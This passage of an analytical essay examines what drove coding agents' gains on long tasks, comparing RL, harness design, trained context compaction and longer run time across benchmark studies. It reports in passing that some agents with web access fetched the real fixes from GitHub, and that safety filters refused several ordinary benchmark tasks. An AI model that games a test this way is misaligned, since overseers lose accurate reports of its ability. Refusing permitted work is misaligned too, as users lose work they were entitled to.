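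This looks more like selection than the discovery of new techniques, but Mehta and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so we can't tell how often the starting model would have succeeded with more attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model went from solving none of 66 tasks to solving five, but a model with a 2% chance on every task would solve none in a single run about a quarter of the time. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks. They tested the trained model only once on each benchmark, but the improvement across five independent sets of tasks is unlikely to be chance.

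### Why selection matters on long tasks

Even if RL adds no new abilities, it can greatly increase the length of the tasks that an agent completes. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step fails independently with probability $q$, and a single failure ruins the attempt. The agent completes the task with probability $(1-q)^n$, which falls to one half when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

| Failure rate per step | Length completed half the time | Success on 400 steps | At least one success in 64 attempts at 400 steps |
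|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 1.8% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 13% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 67% | over 99% |

If every step must succeed, cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task an agent can complete half the time, from about 69 steps to 138. The improvement is hard to notice on any single step, because the agent already succeeded 99% of the time. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on a 400-step task from 1.8% to 67%. The gain is smaller under pass@64, which counts a task as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds, because the original agent already scores about 69%.

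METR's time horizon depends on how often single attempts succeed, so this change would increase it tenfold if tasks that take people longer need proportionally more steps. Users would notice the change too. Few people want to run an agent 64 times, and pass@64 also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked.

The distinction between selecting and adding abilities becomes less meaningful for very long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step completes a 2,000-step task about once in 540 million attempts. If RL makes the agent reliable enough to complete the task, we could call this selection, because it could already do each step, or a new ability, because it could not in practice complete the whole task.

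Real agents don't fit this model exactly, because they can notice an error and fix it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps and recovers from half of those mistakes. Its rate of fatal errors is then 1% per step. If RL teaches it to recover from three quarters of its mistakes, that rate falls to 0.5% and the agent can complete tasks twice as long, even though it still makes a mistake on 2% of its steps. This is close to what Zhu and colleagues found, and it explains why their RL models showed an advantage only when they had enough turns.

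Failures aren't independent either. An agent that overlooks a requirement at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still fail. It may overlook the same requirement in every attempt, so more attempts would help less than the formula predicts. The table shows how small gains in reliability can add up, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular RL run will increase the length of tasks an agent can complete.

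### Tasks that never succeed

Whichever side is right, RL depends on what the model can do when training starts, because a group of rollouts that all fail provides no learning signal. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Even with groups that large, RL has trouble finding solutions so rare that a pass@128 test misses them.

This minimum may help explain why Cursor's models with lower prediction loss got higher rewards in RL. It also means a lab can't make up for a weak model just by buying harder environments.

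Developers can lower the minimum by rewarding partial success. Mehta and colleagues gave each rollout credit for the share of required checks it passed, but none if it broke existing behaviour. If no rollout in a group solves the whole task, one that passes nine of 12 checks still gets more credit than one that passes three. Partial credit is especially useful for near-misses, but it doesn't help when every attempt at a task scores zero.

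The minimum success rate also applies only at a given moment in training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% can become learnable after training on the others. But a task at 0% may be impossible, so it helps to have a person solve it first without seeing the answer. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, developers might replace it with a harder one.

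Suppose a job has two independent parts, and the model succeeds at each 2% of the time. It completes the whole job about once in 2,500 attempts, so a group of 64 rollouts has only about a 3% chance of containing a success. RL can still train each part separately. If it raises both success rates to 50%, the model completes the whole job 25% of the time, and RL can then train on the whole job too. Each round only reinforces things the model already does, but after several rounds the model may reliably complete work that the starting model would not have finished in thousands of attempts.

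## The same model with a different harness or more run-time computation

Midtraining, imitation and RL all change a model's weights. An agent can also improve with its weights fixed, if developers rewrite the harness or users let it work for longer. The more of the progress since 2024 came from such changes, the less credit training deserves. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, researchers have run one model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness.

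### What a harness does on a long task

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) divides a harness into a control loop, a set of tools and a way of managing the context. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, gives the model only a command line for reading files, editing code and running tests. It keeps the whole history, so an attempt ends when the history outgrows the context window. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for searching and editing files, and they compact the history when it gets too long.

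Small differences between harnesses can end a long attempt. If a response reaches its length limit halfway through an edit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that 34 of one model's attempts in OpenCode ended this way, and all but one failed.

Context management matters most when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the agent solved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 43 when the harness supplied the full history. The same settings also helped three other models. This is good evidence that a harness can matter a great deal, but commercial coding agents in 2026 typically had context windows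 at least ten times as large.

### One model, two scores

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists two Terminal-Bench scores for several models:

| Model | First score | Source of first score | Developer's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | Cursor's harness | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 | Cursor's harness | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | Cursor's harness | 75.1 |
| GLM-5 | 59.6 | Cursor's harness | 56.2 |
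| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1 | leaderboard, Claude Code | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | leaderboard, Claude Code | 65.4 |

The gap for GPT-5.3 Codex is 12.5 points, but the harness can't account for all of it. OpenAI's safety filters refused three of the tasks, and Cursor scored those as failures. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the refusals explain up to 3.4 points. For GPT-5.4, five refusals explain up to 5.6 points of the 8.6-point gap. Differences in prompts, reasoning effort, time limits or luck could explain some of the rest. GLM-5 scored higher in Cursor's harness than in its developer's test.

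Pairs like these can distort comparisons between generations. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the score rose by 6.0 points in Cursor's tests and by 12.9 in OpenAI's. Taking the old score from one column and the new score from the other would give an improvement of either 4.3 or 14.6 points.

A harness that feeds the model more text isn't necessarily better. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another, even though the first used about 65 times as many input tokens.

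### Whether a new harness changes more than a second run

Most of these figures come from a single run, and agents don't solve exactly the same tasks each time. Liu and Han therefore compared changing the harness with running the same agent again. They tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, including all 45 tasks that would take a person more than an hour. For some of the models, the table shows how many of those 45 tasks each one solved, with repeated runs separated by commas.

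| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

When the same agent ran twice, the outcome typically differed on 13% of the 45 tasks. Switching harnesses also changed the outcome on 13%, and switching models changed it on 26%. No harness was consistently best. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much text in its instructions and tool descriptions.

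OpenCode, however, trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, probably because of the cut-off responses. It led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the harder tasks. The same harness can therefore help one model and hurt another. The comparison could also have missed small effects, because with only 45 tasks a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

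Liu and Han blocked internet access during these runs. In earlier runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A harness with a web search tool can therefore raise a benchmark score without making the agent better at programming.

*ShellBench* (2026) tested eleven models in five harnesses on tasks that aren't mainly about coding, and also found that the model mattered more than the harness. Depending on the harness, a model's score typically differed from its average by 1.4 to 4.7 points. Across all combinations of model and harness, scores ranged from 15.1% to 65.3%.

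### A year of harness development

If better harnesses had caused much of the recent progress, a current model should do worse in an old harness. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. On the 45 harder tasks, its results were within one task of those in the current release. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) kept the model fixed across 35 releases of another harness, Qwen Code. Token use nearly doubled, but the agent solved no more tasks overall.

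These tests show that a newer harness adds little for a fixed model over the periods they cover. They are weaker evidence about 2024, when agents were newer and context windows were often smaller. Anthropic observed at that time that outside developers had greatly raised SWE-bench scores without changing the model.

AI agents that improve other agents have also achieved larger gains through training than by editing the harness. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a research agent could change a weaker coding agent's training data, training method and harness. Editing only the harness raised the weaker agent's SWE-bench Verified score from 32.9% to 38.0%. In another run, the research agent Kimi K3 was free to change anything but left the harness alone, and the weaker agent reached 51.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, editing only the harness brought no gain. A skilled engineer might have improved the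 harness more, so these results are weak evidence of how much harness changes can achieve.

### Old and new models in a simple harness

METR's time horizons are the best evidence on long tasks, because METR makes most of its measurements in two general harnesses. One, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, adds more stages before each step. An adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate the proposals. When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, it re-tested 14 models on the same tasks and evaluation software. The 91-fold rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 therefore can't have come from Claude Code or Codex.

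These general harnesses might have understated what the newest models could do. To check, METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we'd expect if there were no difference. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR's versions of the two products were still rough. People also mostly use both products with a human checking in, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help even though no user was present.

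Results on shorter tasks are similar. In Vals AI's minimal harness, Opus 5 scored more than 20 points higher than Opus 4.5. But the harness can affect even a comparison between two model generations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved eight more hard tasks than V4-Flash in OpenCode, but slightly fewer in mini-SWE-agent.

Nik Pash, head of AI at Cline, which makes a coding agent, argues in *Hard-Won Lessons from Building Effective AI Coding Agents* (2025) that elaborate harnesses are becoming obsolete as models become more capable. He says developers built search indexes and complicated tool systems to make up for weak models, and that these now get in the way of strong ones. His example is Gemini 3, which beat most other combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench while using Terminus, a deliberately basic harness.

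That example shows that a strong model in a simple harness can beat weaker models in elaborate ones, but not that Gemini 3 would have gained nothing from a better harness. The controlled comparisons mostly support Pash for harnesses that already work properly. They give less support to his other claim, that every jump in agents' reliability came from an RL environment. He gives no experiment to support it, and Google credited much of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining. Pash also used the talk to announce Cline's own set of environments.

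### Context compaction, prompted and trained

On a very long task, even a large context window fills up. The harness usually asks a model to summarize the history, then replaces the history with the summary. Some harnesses just drop the oldest text. Either way, the agent can lose something it needs later, such as the reason it abandoned an earlier approach.

Cursor trains its Composer models to write these summaries. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe the procedure:

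1. The model works until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness asks it to summarise.
3. The model thinks about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. It continues with the summary, its plan, the remaining tasks and a count of earlier summaries.

During RL, a single rollout can include several such cycles. Suppose the model writes some work $y_1$, a summary $s_1$ and more work $y_2$ that completes the task. If $A$ is the rollout's advantage, a simplified form of the quantity that training increases is

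$$A\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(s_1 \mid x, y_1) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, s_1)\big].$$

The same $A$ multiplies all three terms. If the attempt succeeds and $A = +0.75$, training makes the summary more likely along with the code. If the summary omits a vital fact and the attempt fails, with $A = -0.25$, training makes that summary less likely. Nobody has to grade the summary itself. This method also lets the model learn from attempts much longer than its context window.

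Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully written prompt for summaries. The prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and it produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise and wrote about 1,000 tokens. On hard software tasks with a limit of 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, the trained summaries halved the error from compaction. Composer had practised its own kind of summary throughout RL, which may have put the prompted version at a disadvantage.

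In one case, an early version of Composer had to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. It worked for 170 turns and summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary included the simulator's unusual system calls, the compiler settings that had fixed a crash and the address where the program still stopped. Cursor reports that the model solved the task, which several strong models had failed.

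OpenAI made a similar change with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, released in November 2025, which it calls its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, 2025). OpenAI says the model worked on a task for more than 24 hours in internal tests, although The Decoder noted that the company gave no details of the work. The new model scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 52.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 73.7%. But OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning setting and had also updated the underlying model, so these gains can't be credited to compaction alone.

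The 24 hours that OpenAI reports measure how long the agent worked, whereas METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and considered this in line with the existing trend. Trained compaction evidently didn't produce a sudden jump on METR's tasks.

Trained compaction belongs to both the harness and RL explanations. The skill is in the weights, but it is useless if the harness never prompts the model for a summary, and a model without that training will write a worse summary when prompted. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) describes other examples, including Moonshot's use of RL to teach Kimi K2.5 to divide work among several sub-agents, each with its own context. This raised its score on a web-research benchmark from 60.6% to 78.4%.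 As models increasingly train in the harness they will use, it becomes less meaningful to ask how much the harness contributed by itself.

### Agents that work for up to 72 hours

*EdgeBench*, a July 2026 paper from ByteDance's Seed team, gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 difficult tasks, 36 of them in software engineering. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. The agents could submit work repeatedly to a hidden grader and use its feedback, and each kept its best score so far. Their weights didn't change, so anything they learned stayed in their context or files.

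In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from the raw data. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 clearly improved its best score. Over 12 hours, that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

Scores on single tasks rose in uneven jumps, but the average over many tasks closely followed a log-sigmoid curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

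$S_{\max}$ is the score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that score, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the curve rises. For a hypothetical agent with $S_{\max} = 60$, $t_{\text{mid}} = 1$ hour and $\beta = 0.5$, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after four and 48 after 16. The first fourfold increase in time adds 10 points and the second adds 8.

The same kind of curve fitted runs of 28 hours and 72 hours, though the 72-hour runs covered only 18 tasks and two models. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs to within about a point. The close fit is less remarkable because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the results are strong evidence of diminishing returns but not of this exact formula.

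On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours. The best of six separate two-hour attempts, which took the same total time, averaged 36.1, so the gains didn't come only from having more chances to get lucky.

METR found much less benefit from a larger token budget. When it raised Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. The kind of task may explain the difference. *EdgeBench* gives credit for every improvement and provides feedback throughout, whereas an agent that mistakenly treats one of METR's tasks as finished would leave the extra tokens unused. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which allows only five submissions. That also fits the idea that newer models benefit from more chances to iterate.

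### Whether older models gain as much from extra time

ByteDance Seed estimates that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It defines learning speed as the average gain in score during two hours of work, measured on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. On these tasks, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released the previous September.

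This trend is evidence for better models, not for run-time computation as a separate cause, because the time was held fixed. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so their gains didn't come only from submitting more often. But models with similar first attempts may still differ in what they learned in training. A model may start with a rough version and then quickly add things it learned in training, which would look like learning during the task.

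On all 134 tasks, the recent models gained more evenly from further time:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain | Gain as a share of the 2-hour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 33% |

The two GPT models allow a rare comparison in which the model and the time vary separately. Moving from GPT-5.4 with two hours to GPT-5.5 with 12 raised the score by 18.7 points. The extra time accounts for 9.6 to 11.6 of those points and the newer model for 7.1 to 9.1, depending on which change is counted first. Because the order shifts each share by only 2 points, the two effects can be separated fairly well here. GPT-5.4 needed about six hours to match GPT-5.5's result at two hours, though unreliable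 service may have hurt GPT-5.4's performance in the second half of its runs.

But GPT-5.4 was already a strong agent, only about seven weeks older than GPT-5.5, so we can't assume that a model from early 2024 would have gained a third from ten more hours.

A better harness may help older models more than newer ones. ByteDance Seed tested a mode on 14 tasks, in which an explicit goal stays in front of the agent until it has checked its work. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 26.1 to 31.8, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 42.6 to 43.1. Pash would predict this difference, but more than four fifths of GPT-5.4's gain came from two tasks. A second method, which repeatedly restarted the agent with a file of progress notes, added 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.8 for GPT-5.5.
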